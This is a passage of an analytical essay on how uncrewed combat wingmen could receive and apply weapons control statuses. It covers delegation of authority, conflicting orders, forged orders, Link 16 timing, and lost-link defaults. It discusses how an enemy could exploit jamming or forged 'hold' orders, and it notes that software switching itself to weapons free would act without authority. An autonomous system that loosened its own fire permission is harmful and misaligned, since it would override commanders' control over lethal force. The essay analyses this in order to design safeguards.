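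The game's designers could choose their numbers for convenience because a mistaken shot in a game kills nobody. They still found three states too coarse for controlling automatic fire, and the Air Force probably would too.

### The autonomy standard

Wingmen running different companies' software need a common way to receive a commander's "weapons tight." The obvious place to look is A-GRA, a standard the Air Force has published, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. It divides the software into flight autonomy, which the aircraft's maker supplies to fly the aircraft, and mission autonomy, which handles the tactics. A weapons control status would presumably belong to mission autonomy.

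The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the public overview of the standard, does not mention a field for weapons permission. The full interface documents may still contain one, since an overview might omit such a detail. Liu and Noble want to streamline the messages between wingmen and the people who direct them, and their examples include "auths". The abbreviation may stand for authorizations or authentication, and their briefing doesn't connect it with weapons.

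A related standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), defines messages for giving orders to aircraft and other systems. Liu and Noble list collaborative combat aircraft and the F-22 among the programs adopting it. The U.S. Air Force's *open-arsenal/uci* (2026) contains version 2.5, released in January 2026, including the file that defines every message. If the standard has a message for weapons control status, that file should define it.

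Even that would not prove that the wingmen use it, because programs may adopt only the UCI messages they need. Liu and Noble also complain that programs write their own extensions to the standard and then need translators to exchange messages. They plan to fix this with version 3.0, which would have a core set of messages that all programs share. Weapons control status ought to be in that core, since a translation error between "tight" and "free" could kill someone.

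Software can also receive the word "tight" correctly and apply it wrongly. In the example above, wingman 3 received every order correctly and still fired under weapons hold. To prevent this, the Air Force would have to standardize the behavior as well as the message, for instance by running every company's software through the same test cases. Liu and Noble describe a common test harness for A-GRA and work on "testable pre-conditions", which could be used for this if somebody wrote the cases. The Naval Postgraduate School's *simpleType dadmRiskElementNames*, a list of risk questions for autonomous systems, includes several about whether all parties use the same definitions.

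Consistency matters more when an aircraft can switch software in flight. The Air Force's overview of A-GRA describes a flight in which a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice. If a wingman did that in combat, the new program would have to keep the current weapons control status, any orders about particular targets, and the labels on all the tracks. If it started from its default setting instead, it could undo a commander's order without anyone noticing.

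### The argument from workload

The best argument for giving wingmen a status is that pilots may not have time for anything else. Trevithick reports that General Cropsey told a conference in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors and aircraft are connected. Cropsey compared a good control system to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. Three familiar words on a screen would be about as simple as such a control can get, though Cropsey did not propose them in the remarks Trevithick quotes.

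Suppose, hypothetically, that each wingman asks for permission to fire once a minute and the pilot needs ten seconds to judge each request. With three wingmen, the low end of the suggested range, the requests would take up half of the pilot's time. With eight, each minute's requests would take 80 seconds to judge, so the pilot couldn't keep up.

A status that lets wingmen fire without asking would remove these requests, but not necessarily the work of identifying targets. Under weapons tight, someone still has to decide which tracks are hostile. A pilot who makes that decision still has to judge every target and saves little more than a tap on the screen. The pilot saves a great deal of time only if software takes over identification, the step that failed with the Tornado and again on Gettysburg.

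Pilots could do less work and still consent to every target if they approved each one once for the whole flight instead of once for each wingman. A status that can forbid an attack but not authorize one would also help. If there are 20 tracks, of which five are friendly, 12 unknown and three hostile, weapons tight would leave the pilot only the three hostile tracks to consider. Better displays may help too. Warner, writing in Stars and Stripes, describes a helmet that BAE Systems is developing to filter information for pilots who command several drones, although the company had only a mock-up in July.

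It will take experiments to find out whether these measures are enough. The October flight could not settle this because the F-22 pilot had only one wingman to direct, and the workload problem starts with the second and third aircraft. In an earlier exercise, described in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, an F-22 pilot also controlled one drone, using a tablet. Cropsey wants to make the errors in simulators first, and simulators seem a sensible place to find out how many requests a pilot can properly judge.

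### One error, four aircraft

The main objection to giving wingmen a weapons control status is that a single setting applies to all of them. If a pilot with four wingmen selects weapons free by mistake, all four get the wrong permission at once. If the wingmen share a track that mislabels a friendly jet, all four may fire at it.

But sharing a label can make a wrongful attack less likely. Suppose each of four wingmen has a 1% chance of labeling a particular friendly jet hostile. If they make their errors independently, the chance that at least one mislabels the jet is about 4%. If they all use one shared label, the chance is 1%, though a shared error could lead all four to fire, and four missiles are much harder to escape than one.

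Shared errors also prevent the wingmen from checking each other. If the rule required two wingmen to agree before either fired, independent errors would satisfy it in only about one in 1,700 encounters. With a shared label, the figure stays at one in 100 because the second wingman repeats the first one's label. A shared error can also recur with every friendly aircraft the wingmen encounter. If nobody has loaded the right IFF codes into the wingmen, as happened with one set of codes at the Patriot battery in 2003, a whole strike group flying home is at risk.

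Crews share errors too, as Gettysburg's watch team did. But the cruiser stopped at the third jet, for whatever reason, while wingmen that all run the same rule would keep going unless someone had programmed them to stop.

A software error can also spread further than one flight. The Air Force's overview lists fleet-wide updating as an advantage of A-GRA, saying that updates can reach "the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously". A faulty version of weapons tight would spread just as fast, and so would its correction. Fast correction is a real advantage over human crews, since the Army was still working on the habits of its Patriot operators more than a decade after 2003, but its usefulness depends on whether anyone finds the fault before it kills someone.

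The simplest protection is probably to limit how much the wingmen can do before a person checks the situation again. The software could let only one wingman fire at a given track, then require the pilot's consent before any of them fires again. This would also save missiles. The YFQ-44A has one weapon station under each wing, so if each station holds one missile, four wingmen firing together at one target would use half of the flight's weapons. The limit would be too slow against a mass attack, so a commander would need a way to lift it.

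Another protection is to run different companies' software on different wingmen, so that one programming error does not affect them all. This helps with faults in the rule but not with a wrong label that all the wingmen receive over the same data link. It also makes them more likely to apply different definitions of weapons hold, as happened with wingman 3.

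## Who may set, loosen or tighten the status

With the three states on a tablet, a pilot could use one touch to change what four wingmen may shoot at. Under current procedure, the pilot would be allowed to do this only if a commander had delegated the authority.

### From the theater to the flight

The joint force commander appoints the area air defense commander, normally an officer who already commands most of the air and missile defense forces and has the means to direct them in real time. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01*, this officer is typically the joint force's air commander.

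The area air defense commander sets the weapons control status for the whole joint force. In a large theater, this commander may propose dividing the area into regions and the regions into sectors, each under an officer with delegated powers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the commander delegate authority over the status to these officers and further down "to the tactical level", but they do not name the lowest unit that may hold it. A battalion headquarters would probably count as tactical, and a flight leader might.

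Each power must be delegated separately. A sector commander may hold engagement authority without being allowed to change the status, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want clear guidance on which powers each subordinate has received. Identification authority, the power to label a track, also matters because someone who holds it can loosen the status's effect on individual tracks without having authority over the status itself. Under weapons tight, for example, an officer who relabels an unknown track as hostile makes it a permitted target, as it would have been under weapons free.

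### Who decides on each shot

Authority to engage a target is often held at a lower level than authority over the status. The level depends on the target, with short-range crews holding the authority for cruise missiles and drones, and sector commanders or their superiors holding it for enemy aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders change these levels during an operation, but advise that a headquarters keep the authority for as long as it can manage the battle adequately.

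The level at which engagement decisions are made varies widely between weapons. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022) leaves these decisions to individual short-range crews, whose weapons may be many miles from their headquarters. Using the system that defends US territory against long-range missiles requires direction from someone to whom the President has delegated the power to release its weapons.

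A flight of uncrewed wingmen could come under several levels of command at once. Suppose it is under weapons tight and meets a cruise missile and a bomber, both labeled hostile. The status permits firing at both, but the pilot might be authorized to approve only the shot at the missile and have to ask the sector about the bomber. The wingmen's software would need a record of who can approve shots at each kind of target.

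If the software then misclassified the bomber as a missile, it would send the request to the wrong person. Something similar happened with the Tornado, when a misclassification let the Patriot crew fire without asking anyone. So a misclassification can lower the level of authority needed to approve a shot, as well as make the shot look justified.

### May a subordinate tighten the status?

Letting subordinates tighten a status but not loosen it would be a safeguard. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a similar one-way rule for air defense warnings, rather than for weapons control status. Regional and sector commanders "may issue higher but not lower" warnings for their areas. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* repeats this rule, and its *ATP 3-01.8* lets any commander raise the warning with the area air defense commander's approval, but not lower it.

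None of the three manuals includes such a rule in its section on weapons control status. The joint manual also binds the Navy, though the Navy's own procedures may add a limit. Whether a sector commander may go from tight to free therefore seems to depend on the area air defense commander, who may delegate the power to tighten the status without the power to loosen it.

It makes sense to treat the two orders differently. Units lose some rest and maintenance time when a warning is raised, whereas neither tightening nor loosening a status is always safe, and tightening it may let a bomber reach people who were relying on the unit to stop it.

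A local commander with no authority over the status can often still make crews more cautious. Weapons free permits fire but does not require it, so the commander can tell the crews to hold back, as long as they can still do their job. Pilots could have the same option with their wingmen. If the tablet let them tighten the status but not loosen it, a mistaken tap could prevent a shot at an enemy but could not add any friendly aircraft to the permitted targets.

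### Acknowledging a transfer

Units sometimes have to transfer authority during a fight. When the transfer is temporary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the unit giving up the authority, the unit receiving it, and the subordinates of both to acknowledge the change. The next higher headquarters also acknowledges it and notifies others.

In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a control center on the ground passes a sector commander's function to an AWACS, an airborne warning and control aircraft. The air and surface fire control units below acknowledge that they now answer to the AWACS. When the center takes the function back, everyone acknowledges again. The Joint Chiefs also advise that a new controller should not take over before it can do the job, and that units should rehearse the change if possible.

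All this is meant to keep a unit from having two controllers or none. A battery that didn't know control had been transferred might wait for orders from a center that had stopped giving them, and doubt a "weapons hold" from the AWACS.

An uncrewed wingman could acknowledge a message almost instantly, but its reply might show only that the message had arrived. It would be more useful if the wingman reported whose orders it now followed, which status was in force, and which tracks had individual orders against them. The new controller could then check whether the report was correct.

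If three wingmen acknowledge a transfer of control and the fourth does not, the flight may have two controllers. One cautious solution is for every wingman to apply the stricter of the two controllers' statuses until the fourth replies. This protects friendly aircraft but gives up some shots at the enemy.

### Four people who might set a wingman's status

It is unclear whom the Air Force would choose to set a status for its wingmen. The four obvious candidates know different things.

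| Candidate | Knows best | May not know | How orders reach the wingmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter pilot leading the formation | The fight nearby and the wingmen's task | Flights that somebody has rerouted elsewhere | Directly, over a fairly short distance |
| Air battle manager on a radar aircraft | Air traffic over a wide area | What the pilot sees or intends | By data link, or through the pilot |
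| Ground operator | The wingmen's faults, fuel and software | The wider fight, unless others share it | By data link, perhaps through a relay |
| Sector commander | The plan, the return routes and the rules | The details of one encounter | Usually through a controller |

The air battle manager, an officer who directs aircraft from the AWACS, is a strong candidate for authority over the status. The U.S. Air Force already considers these officers capable of holding regional or sector authority, along with certain ground control centers and "other specially trained and designated personnel". That last group could in principle include a pilot or a ground operator.

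However, radar aircraft are valuable targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want them stationed where threats are minimal, with fighters to protect them if necessary, so they may be far from the wingmen. Their radars can also fail, as one did on the night of the Gettysburg shooting.

The pilot is best placed to judge a single target but has the least attention to spare and may not know about other aircraft. A jet that looks alone and suspicious from the cockpit may belong to a strike group that the sector commander knows is returning early. In October, an F-22 pilot gave tactical directives to one wingman, but telling an aircraft where to patrol requires much less knowledge of other traffic than deciding which unidentified aircraft it may shoot at.

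A ground operator may be the first to notice that a wingman's IFF equipment has failed. The best response would usually be to stop that one aircraft from firing, much like the Army's "stop fire" order.

Dividing the power therefore makes sense. The sector commander would set the status, and an air battle manager with delegated authority could loosen or tighten it. The pilot could only tighten it, and the ground operator could stop a faulty aircraft. This division is based on what each person is likely to know, but it would need testing because the four could give conflicting orders.

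### Tight, free and hold at once

Suppose a sector is at weapons tight. A pilot leading four wingmen sees an unknown jet heading for a friendly tanker and selects weapons free. Twenty seconds later, a ground operator notices that wingman 2's IFF equipment has failed and sends weapons hold to all four wingmen.

If neither the pilot nor the operator has authority over the status, it is formally weapons tight. The pilot's order counts as a request, and the operator's as a safety warning at most. But software that applied this rule mechanically would ignore the one person who knew about the fault.

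The wingmen could instead follow the latest order, which here would be hold, but their status would then depend on when messages arrived. Three orders can arrive in six sequences, two ending in each status, so four wingmen that received the same orders could finish under three different statuses.

Another possible rule is that the most restrictive order wins. Number the states 0 for hold, 1 for tight and 2 for free. The status in force is then the lowest number among the current orders:

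min(1, 2, 0) = 0, or weapons hold.

This means that every wingman that receives all three orders ends up at hold, whatever the sequence, and that no single person can loosen the status by mistake.

If two bombers labeled hostile arrive next, the operator's hold forbids the wingmen to fire on them unless the bombers attack something the wingmen may defend. The sector's status would have let them fire without that condition. If each wingman carries two missiles, one faulty piece of equipment has made eight missiles unavailable except for that defense.

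A direct order could still release them, but the pilot would need someone with engagement authority over enemy aircraft to give one for each bomber.

This rule also makes a hold easier to impose than to lift. If the sector commander orders weapons tight again, nothing changes, because the operator's hold is still the lowest number. Letting more people order a hold also leads to more mistakes. If each of the four candidates had a mistaken or forgotten hold in force 2% of the time, independently of the others, the wingmen would be at hold needlessly about 8% of the time.

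Narrower orders would avoid most of this. The operator could stop only wingman 2, leaving six missiles available. The sector commander could be given explicit power to cancel someone else's hold, preferably after hearing the reason for it. The pilot could have asked for an order to engage only the unknown jet, which would have protected the tanker without exposing every unidentified aircraft within the wingmen's reach, as weapons free would have.

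### Handing wingmen to another service or an ally

The U.S. Army already has a way to let another service control its weapons. It normally gives the area air defense commander tactical control, which covers how batteries are used and what they fire at. The Army keeps responsibility for matters such as supply, discipline and training. It concedes that this separation "can appear problematic", because battery commanders must defend important sites but may fire only as the engagement authority allows.

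The Army puts a fire control officer and two assistants beside the commander who holds engagement authority, sometimes aboard an AWACS, to link that commander with Army units. The team works around the clock and needs the shared air picture and a communications line to those units. A Navy or Marine sector that received uncrewed Air Force wingmen could use a similar officer, who would know how each company's software responds to "weapons tight".

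Different services may also control the same aircraft differently. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Control of Aircraft and Missiles* (1998), the Air Force prefers positive control, in which a controller tracks and directs each mission, while the Marines combine it with procedural control, which relies on rules agreed in advance. The U.S. Army counts a weapons control status as procedural control and a fire control order as positive control.

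The comparison is old, but if the habits persist, the same status could mean different things in practice. Under weapons tight, a wingman might need a controller's approval for each target in an Air Force sector but only the leading pilot's approval in a Marine sector. The pilot's tablet would show the same word in both sectors, so a handover has to state who approves each kind of shot as well as the status.

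Handovers between allies may become common. Newdick (2026) reports in *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies To Join The Collaborative* that allied interest in uncrewed wingmen is growing, and that US Air Forces in Europe is working to make the various aircraft operate together. American and allied pilots might one day lead each other's uncrewed wingmen.

Where the United States has not ratified a multinational procedure, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell US commanders to evaluate it and follow it where applicable and consistent with US law, regulations and doctrine. A commander can make that judgment before the fighting starts. Someone would have to decide in advance which allied officers' orders an uncrewed wingman accepts, and on what matters, because its software can't make the judgment when an order arrives.

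Labels need the same attention because an ally may assign them. Edition C of NATO's *AJP-3.3.5*, which covers airspace control, adds AWACS as an identification authority. If an allied AWACS crew labeled a track hostile, an American wingman under weapons tight could gain permission to fire without any American having judged the target. The wingman could accept an allied "friendly" label at once but ask an American to confirm a "hostile" one. That would slow the defense, however, and the alliance would lose much of the benefit of a shared picture if it had to check every label twice.

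### Forged orders

The U.S. Army expects enemies to attack tactical voice and data networks. An enemy would have reason to forge a status, because a false "weapons free" could lead uncrewed wingmen to fire on friendly aircraft, and a false "weapons hold" could keep them from attacking enemy aircraft.

US forces generally send a status by voice and text chat, not over tactical data links, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A person who receives a strange order can ask for a code, recognize the caller's voice or check with someone else. For an uncrewed wingman, somebody would have to convert the spoken order into a digital message, and could make a typing error or be fooled by a forged voice.

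A digital signature would protect the message itself. The sender's equipment uses a secret key to compute a signature from the order's exact text, and the wingman checks it with a matching public key. If an enemy changes "hold" to "free" in transit, the check fails. The wingman carries only the public key, so an enemy who recovered a crashed aircraft could not use its key to forge orders to the others.

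When all members of an encrypted network share the same keys, encryption shows that a message came from someone on the network, but not who sent it.

Even a valid signature leaves several problems. An enemy could record a genuine "weapons free" order and resend it the next day, so each order needs a serial number and an expiry time. The wingman also needs a list of who holds which powers, and someone has to update it after every transfer. A signature also can't show whether the sender has made a mistake or an enemy has taken over the sender's equipment.

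If aircraft follow the most restrictive order they receive, a forged hold is more useful to an enemy than a forged free. The forged free has no effect while any genuine order is stricter, but one forged hold stops the whole flight from firing. A wingman that receives a hold it can't verify could obey it for, say, 30 seconds while asking for confirmation. This limits the harm from a forgery without ignoring an order that might save a friendly pilot. The software would also have to limit how often unverified holds could stop the wingman, or the enemy could keep sending them.

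### Should software change its own status?

Letting software tighten its own permission to fire is fairly easy to justify. A wingman that holds fire because its IFF equipment has failed, or because it no longer knows where it is, breaks no order. It must tell the pilot immediately, since the pilot may be relying on its missiles. The main danger is that every wingman might react to the same fault at once. If an enemy learned that jamming satellite navigation made them hold fire, it could easily stop them all from firing.

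Unlike tightening, loosening the status requires a commander's authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow control of the status to be delegated to "subordinate commanders", which does not include software. An uncrewed wingman that switched to weapons free on its own assessment of the situation would therefore be acting without authority.

A conditional order is harder to classify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to "establish conditions for automatic permissions", among other ways of keeping a defense responsive. They probably did not have uncrewed wingmen in mind, but a commander could use the same idea to order weapons tight until 6 a.m. and weapons free afterwards. The wingman would loosen its status without a new order, but a person would have made the decision in advance, and the software would only check the time.

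"Weapons free if a mass attack begins" would require much more of the software, because it would have to decide from its tracks and labels whether an attack was under way. False tracks like the ones Patriot produced in 1991 could then loosen the status just when the labels were least reliable. A commander who wanted this condition could have the software propose the change and a person confirm it. That person would make one decision for the whole flight instead of one for every target.

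## How fast a change takes effect, and what happens when the link is lost

An order to tighten the status has no effect until the wingmen's software applies it, and aircraft keep moving in the meantime. Two jets flying toward each other at a combined 1,000 knots close about 17 nautical miles in one minute and 83 in five. Suppose a friendly strike group is 80 nautical miles from four wingmen and closing at that speed, and the wingmen are under weapons free and can fire at 30 nautical miles. The commander has three minutes to get weapons tight into force before the strike group comes within range. If the change takes five minutes, the two groups will have passed each other before it applies, assuming no wingman fires.

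### Where the time goes

The delay starts when events make the old status wrong, which may be well before anyone orders a change. Someone has to notice, someone with authority has to decide, the order has to reach the wingmen, and their software has to apply it. Even then, a missile launched under the old status may still be in flight. If the missile averages 2,000 knots and its target approaches at 500, a shot from 30 nautical miles takes about 43 seconds to arrive.

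The other times in this table are invented, but they show which steps a better link could shorten.

| Step | By voice, through the pilot | By data link, straight to the wingmen |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the need | 60 s | 60 s |
| Deciding | 20 s | 20 s |
| Sending the order | 20 s | Up to 12 s |
| Acknowledging it | 10 s | Happens afterwards |
| Applying the new rule | 10 s to enter it on a tablet | Almost none |
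| Total until the new status is in force | 120 s | About 92 s |
| Flight of a missile already launched | 43 s | 43 s |

Both routes meet the three-minute limit, and the data link saves 28 seconds, or about eight miles of closing distance. But a faster link would not shorten the 80 seconds that people spend noticing and deciding in either case. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, the staff officer who could have ordered a halt gave no order for almost five minutes.

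A pilot normally repeats a spoken order before acting on it, while software can apply the order first and reply afterwards. The commander still needs the reply, because if three wingmen confirm weapons tight and the fourth does not reply, the commander has to assume that the fourth is still at weapons free and steer the strike group away from it.

As with the firing rules on Aegis ships, a late change is more dangerous when the commander is tightening the status than when loosening it. So it makes sense for wingmen to apply a stricter status as soon as it arrives. An order that loosens the status could name a start time so that all the wingmen change together.

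A U.S. Marine Corps training manual (2021) requires sector air defense commanders to ensure "timely execution of delegated authorities" during an exercise, but its standard for that event gives no number of seconds. It is unclear whether the Army sets a time limit for passing on a change in status. The Marines require a detailed time-distance analysis when officers decide how many fighters to keep on patrol or on alert, and the same analysis could produce a limit for status changes, as in the example of the strike group. Designers of a wingman would need such a limit because they can't test software against a requirement that says only "timely".

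### From voice and chat to a data link

A status is usually passed by voice and text chat, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff leave the method to each area's air defense plan and the instructions that go with it. A commander could therefore add a data link without waiting for new doctrine.

Voice has advantages for people. It reaches soldiers with machine guns, who are under the same status as everyone else but may have no data-link terminal. It also lets a commander give an order such as "tight in the north until the strikers are home" and trust crews to interpret it.

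A wingman's software needs the same order as a digital message with separate, exact fields. Speech recognition could turn the commander's words into text, but somebody would still have to decide which line on the map "the north" means and which event counts as the strikers being home. The headquarters that issues the order is probably the best place to create the message, because the people there know what they meant.

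Crews would still need to hear the order, so each one would go out twice, by voice and as a message to the wingmen. If a controller announces weapons tight and forgets to send the message, the pilot will believe the wingmen have changed status when they haven't. The tablet should therefore display the status each wingman reports, not the one the pilot last heard or selected.

Link 16 already has a message type that looks suitable, called J9.0 Command. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) lists it as carrying "weapons condition orders" along with threat warnings and alert states. The weapons condition orders are probably the three statuses, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe free and tight as orders that impose a "status or condition". The message type dates back to at least 2000, when it appeared in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction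 to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide*, a manual for all four services that uses an older name for Link 16. So the preference for voice in 2017 was not due to the lack of a digital message.

However, the message might not reach a wingman. Link 16 planners divide participants into command-and-control units, such as radar aircraft and control centers, and all others, such as fighters. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, Command messages travel mainly among the command-and-control units. A controller sends fighters their assignments and headings on a separate set of channels. If planners treated a wingman as a fighter, they would have to add it to the recipients of Command messages.

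Controllers already use another message, J12.0 Mission Assignment, to assign missions to fighters and designate targets. The receiving aircraft replies about receipt and compliance. The message therefore suits an order to engage a particular track, but it was probably not meant for a standing rule about every track in an area.

### How long Link 16 takes

Link 16 participants take turns transmitting in time slots. Each second has 128 slots, and the pattern of 1,536 slots repeats every 12 seconds. A unit with only one slot in the pattern might wait almost 12 seconds to send an order, which is the figure in the table. With 12 evenly spaced slots, it would wait at most one second. A relay aircraft needs another slot to pass the order on, so each relay adds a further wait.

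The size of the order hardly affects the delay, because two bits are enough to distinguish three statuses and the smallest standard transmission carries 210 bits of data. The radio signal crosses 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. Computers at both ends add processing time, which engineers would have to measure on the actual aircraft.

Messages can also go missing. The Air Land Sea Application Center notes that the Air Force normally lets fighters in a flight choose their slots at random from a shared pool. If two aircraft transmit in the same slot, each receiver gets only the nearer one's message. If five aircraft each pick one of 20 slots, an order has about a 19% chance of colliding with at least one other message. If the sender repeats the order twice in new random slots, the chance that all three copies collide is below 1%. It is safer to give whoever sends the status a reserved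 slot.

These figures apply only if the wingmen use Link 16. F-22s also have a private data link within their own flights that is designed to be hard to detect, and the Air Force may give the wingmen something similar.

### Hold fire as an emergency brake

A change of status affects only future shots. If a commander orders weapons hold one second after a wingman fires at a friendly jet, the missile keeps going. The order for that situation is hold fire, because it also covers missiles in flight where the technology allows.

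Whether the shooter can call off a missile after launch depends on how the missile finds its target. A heat-seeking missile that needs nothing from the shooter after launch cannot be called off. Some radar-guided missiles home on energy that the shooter's radar bounces off the target, and they usually miss if the shooter switches that radar off. Others receive corrections by radio until their own seeker takes over. The shooter can abort one of these if its designers provided an abort command and the shooter is still in contact with it.

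For that last kind, stopping the corrections may not be enough. The missile could fly on to the last predicted meeting point, switch on its seeker and attack whatever it finds there. According to Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot missile did much the same when it went after a false track and its seeker found a real jet.

Northrop Grumman's 2014 list of Link 16 messages includes two that are not in the message catalog from 2000. J11.1 carries a controller's directives to a weapon, and J11.0 carries the weapon's replies. A missile that could use these messages might accept an abort from someone other than the aircraft that fired it, which would be useful if an enemy had just shot that aircraft down. However, Northrop Grumman's short descriptions of the messages do not mention an abort.

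In the earlier example, the missile needs 43 seconds to reach a jet 30 miles away. If it stops accepting commands when its seeker takes over for the last ten miles, a hold fire order has to arrive within 29 seconds of launch. On the invented figures, sending the order by voice and having the pilot enter it would take 40 seconds, including the read-back, which is too late. The data link would take 12 seconds, leaving 17 for someone to notice the mistake. The person best placed to notice it is probably one who sees the launch and already knows where the friendly aircraft are.

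Another drawback of hold fire is that it stops good shots as well as bad ones. If four wingmen have six missiles on their way to enemy bombers and one on its way to a friendly aircraft, a hold fire order to the whole flight could save the friendly crew but let the bombers through. A way to abort a single missile would avoid that choice. A mistaken change to weapons hold does less immediate harm than a mistaken hold fire order, because the commander can reverse it and the wingmen still have their missiles.

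The order to stop travels over a link, usually the same one that carries the status. A wingman that has lost contact is more dangerous than one under the same status with a working link, because nobody can order it to stop when it makes a mistake.

### How links fail

Link 16 is hard to jam. Terminals hop among 51 frequencies about 77,000 times a second, in a pattern an enemy can't predict without the key. The network has no central station whose loss would bring it down, and it can run for hours after losing the unit that provides the reference time. An enemy can still try to cut American aircraft off from their commanders by jamming, a tactic the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend against enemy aircraft.

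Links also fail without enemy action. Link 16 needs a line of sight unless another unit relays the signal. For a ground antenna 100 feet high, the curve of the earth blocks the line of sight to an aircraft at 1,000 feet beyond about 50 nautical miles, and to one at 30,000 feet beyond about 225. A wingman that descends to chase a cruise missile might lose its link to the ground station within seconds.

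A wingman that receives nothing cannot tell whether the commander has sent no orders or the orders are not getting through. One solution is to repeat the current status every 12 seconds, even if it has not changed. A few missed repeats would then show that the link had failed, and a wingman that regained contact would receive the current status within about 12 seconds. Without repeats, a wingman that missed a change while disconnected might reconnect and continue under the old status.

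The link may also fail in only one direction. Jamming drowns out signals at the receiver, so a wingman close to a jammer might be unable to receive while its transmissions still reach the pilot. The pilot would see the wingman still reporting its position and might assume that it was getting orders too. If each report included the time of the last order received, the pilot would notice that newer orders were not getting through.

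Wingmen that lose Link 16 lose their orders and also the identity and position that each participant regularly broadcasts over the network. The Air Land Sea Application Center counts these broadcasts among Link 16's most important benefits because they help prevent friendly fire. Jamming may also affect IFF. Link 16 uses frequencies between 960 and 1,215 megahertz, with gaps to avoid interfering with IFF, but a jammer powerful enough to cover the whole band would fill those gaps too. The wingmen would then lose their orders and their two best ways of recognizing friends at the same time.

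### The rule for crews

A missile battery that loses contact with its headquarters continues to follow its existing rules and status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say its commander "assumes full responsibility" for its weapons.

This works fairly well because a person takes responsibility when the link is lost. A battery commander who lost contact at midnight under weapons free can reason at dawn that the raid is over, that the status has probably changed and that the next jet may well be friendly. The rule does not require the commander to shoot. An uncrewed wingman has nobody aboard to take responsibility or have doubts, so software that copied the rule would keep the old status without the human judgment that makes keeping it acceptable.

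A wingman may also lose contact with the sector commander while keeping its link to the pilot. This need not count as a lost link, because the pilot can receive the order by voice and pass it on. The harder case is a wingman that cannot reach anyone with authority over it.

### Four designs and two cases

A designer could have the isolated wingman do one of four things:

- keep the last status it received
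- drop to weapons hold at once
- step down by stages, say from free to tight after ten minutes and to hold after thirty
- follow a schedule of changes that the commander set before takeoff

Suppose the commander's schedule calls for weapons tight until 2:30 a.m., while a strike group returns, and then weapons free, because everyone should be back and planners expect a raid. The change happens on time, but at 2:35 the wingmen lose all contact.

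In the first case, a damaged jet from the strike group is late. The commander learns this at 2:40 and orders weapons tight, but the order does not reach the wingmen. The jet arrives at 2:50 with a dead transponder. In the second case, an enemy has jammed the link to disarm the wingmen, and bombers arrive at 2:50. In both cases, the wingmen have no shared labels, so their software classes the arriving aircraft as unknown. Neither the jet nor the bombers attack a wingman.

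| Design | Status at 2:50 | Late friendly jet | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last status | Free | May fire: wrong | May fire: right |
| Drop to hold | Hold | May not fire: right | May not fire: wrong |
| Step down | Tight | May not fire: right | May not fire: wrong |
| Follow the schedule | Free | May fire: wrong | May fire: right |

Every design gets exactly one of the two cases right. In both, the software has an unknown track, a dead link and a clock showing 2:50, so any rule based only on those facts must treat the late jet and the bombers alike. The designs differ in which case they get wrong and in how easily an enemy can cause that mistake.

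**Keeping the last status** gives a jammer the least control, but the status may become outdated. If a commander changes it once an hour on average, at random times, the chance that it is still current is about 85% after ten minutes and 61% after thirty. The design also does less against the bombers than the table suggests. If the last status had been weapons tight, the wingmen could have fired only at tracks labeled hostile, and the jamming had cut off the people and sensors that would have supplied that label. A jammer can therefore make weapons tight almost as restrictive as weapons hold.

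**Dropping to hold** protects the late jet, but it lets an enemy take four armed aircraft out of the defense by breaking the link for a minute. A ridge between a wingman and its relay can do the same. The link may also fail just when the aircraft are needed, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff list a spike in enemy electronic warfare as a possible sign that an attack is coming. The wingmen could still defend themselves, but bombers heading for a port could fly around them.

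**Stepping down** leaves an aircraft's status unchanged during short gaps in the link, which are probably the most common kind. But an enemy who knows that the first step comes after ten minutes will start jamming eleven minutes before the bombers arrive, so that the aircraft are already under a more restrictive status. A friendly jet that turns up at 2:44 is also still at risk. If wingmen lose contact at different times, the flight may be under two statuses at once. Commanders could vary the timer from one mission to the next to make it harder to exploit.

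**Following the schedule** is attractive because a commander thought about the schedule beforehand. It also fits the Joint Chiefs of Staff's preference for responses that units have developed, tested and rehearsed in advance. Jamming can't alter the schedule, but the commander can't alter it either once the link is down. If the wingmen had lost contact at 2:20 instead, they would have loosened their own status to free at 2:30, and nobody could have cancelled the change. Under the first design they would have stayed at tight and not fired on the late jet. A sensible amendment is to let an isolated wingman carry out only the scheduled changes that tighten its status.

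### Could the wingman tell the cases apart?

A receiver can often distinguish jamming from an ordinary loss of signal, because jamming fills the channel with noise. Jamming is some evidence that an unknown track is hostile. Suppose one unknown track in 20 is hostile on an ordinary night, and jamming is 20 times as likely when the track is hostile as when it is not. Jamming then raises the odds that the track is hostile from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of about 51%. If a mistaken shot and a missed bomber do equal harm, that is barely enough to justify firing, and nearly half the shots would hit aircraft that were not hostile.

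An enemy that learned that jamming made the wingmen quicker to shoot could also jam them while an American strike group was on its way home, so that the wingmen might fire on it.

Unlike a missile battery, the wingman can also move. It could climb to regain line of sight, or fly toward the pilot until the link returns. It could also take a closer look at the unknown aircraft with a camera, though at night and at these speeds that may not help much to identify it. Withdrawing is safer for friendly aircraft, but it leaves the gap in the defense that the enemy was jamming the link to create.

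No single lost-link default suits every mission. Where friendly aircraft are due to return, switching from free to tight looks better to me than any of the four designs unmodified, because it protects unidentified friendly aircraft and still permits shots at tracks that somebody labeled hostile before the link failed. Those labels would need a short time limit. Over open sea with no friendly or civilian traffic, keeping the last status may be reasonable. The commander could choose the default before takeoff, along with the status, and could set separate defaults for cruise missiles and aircraft, since shooting down a missile by mistake kills no crew.

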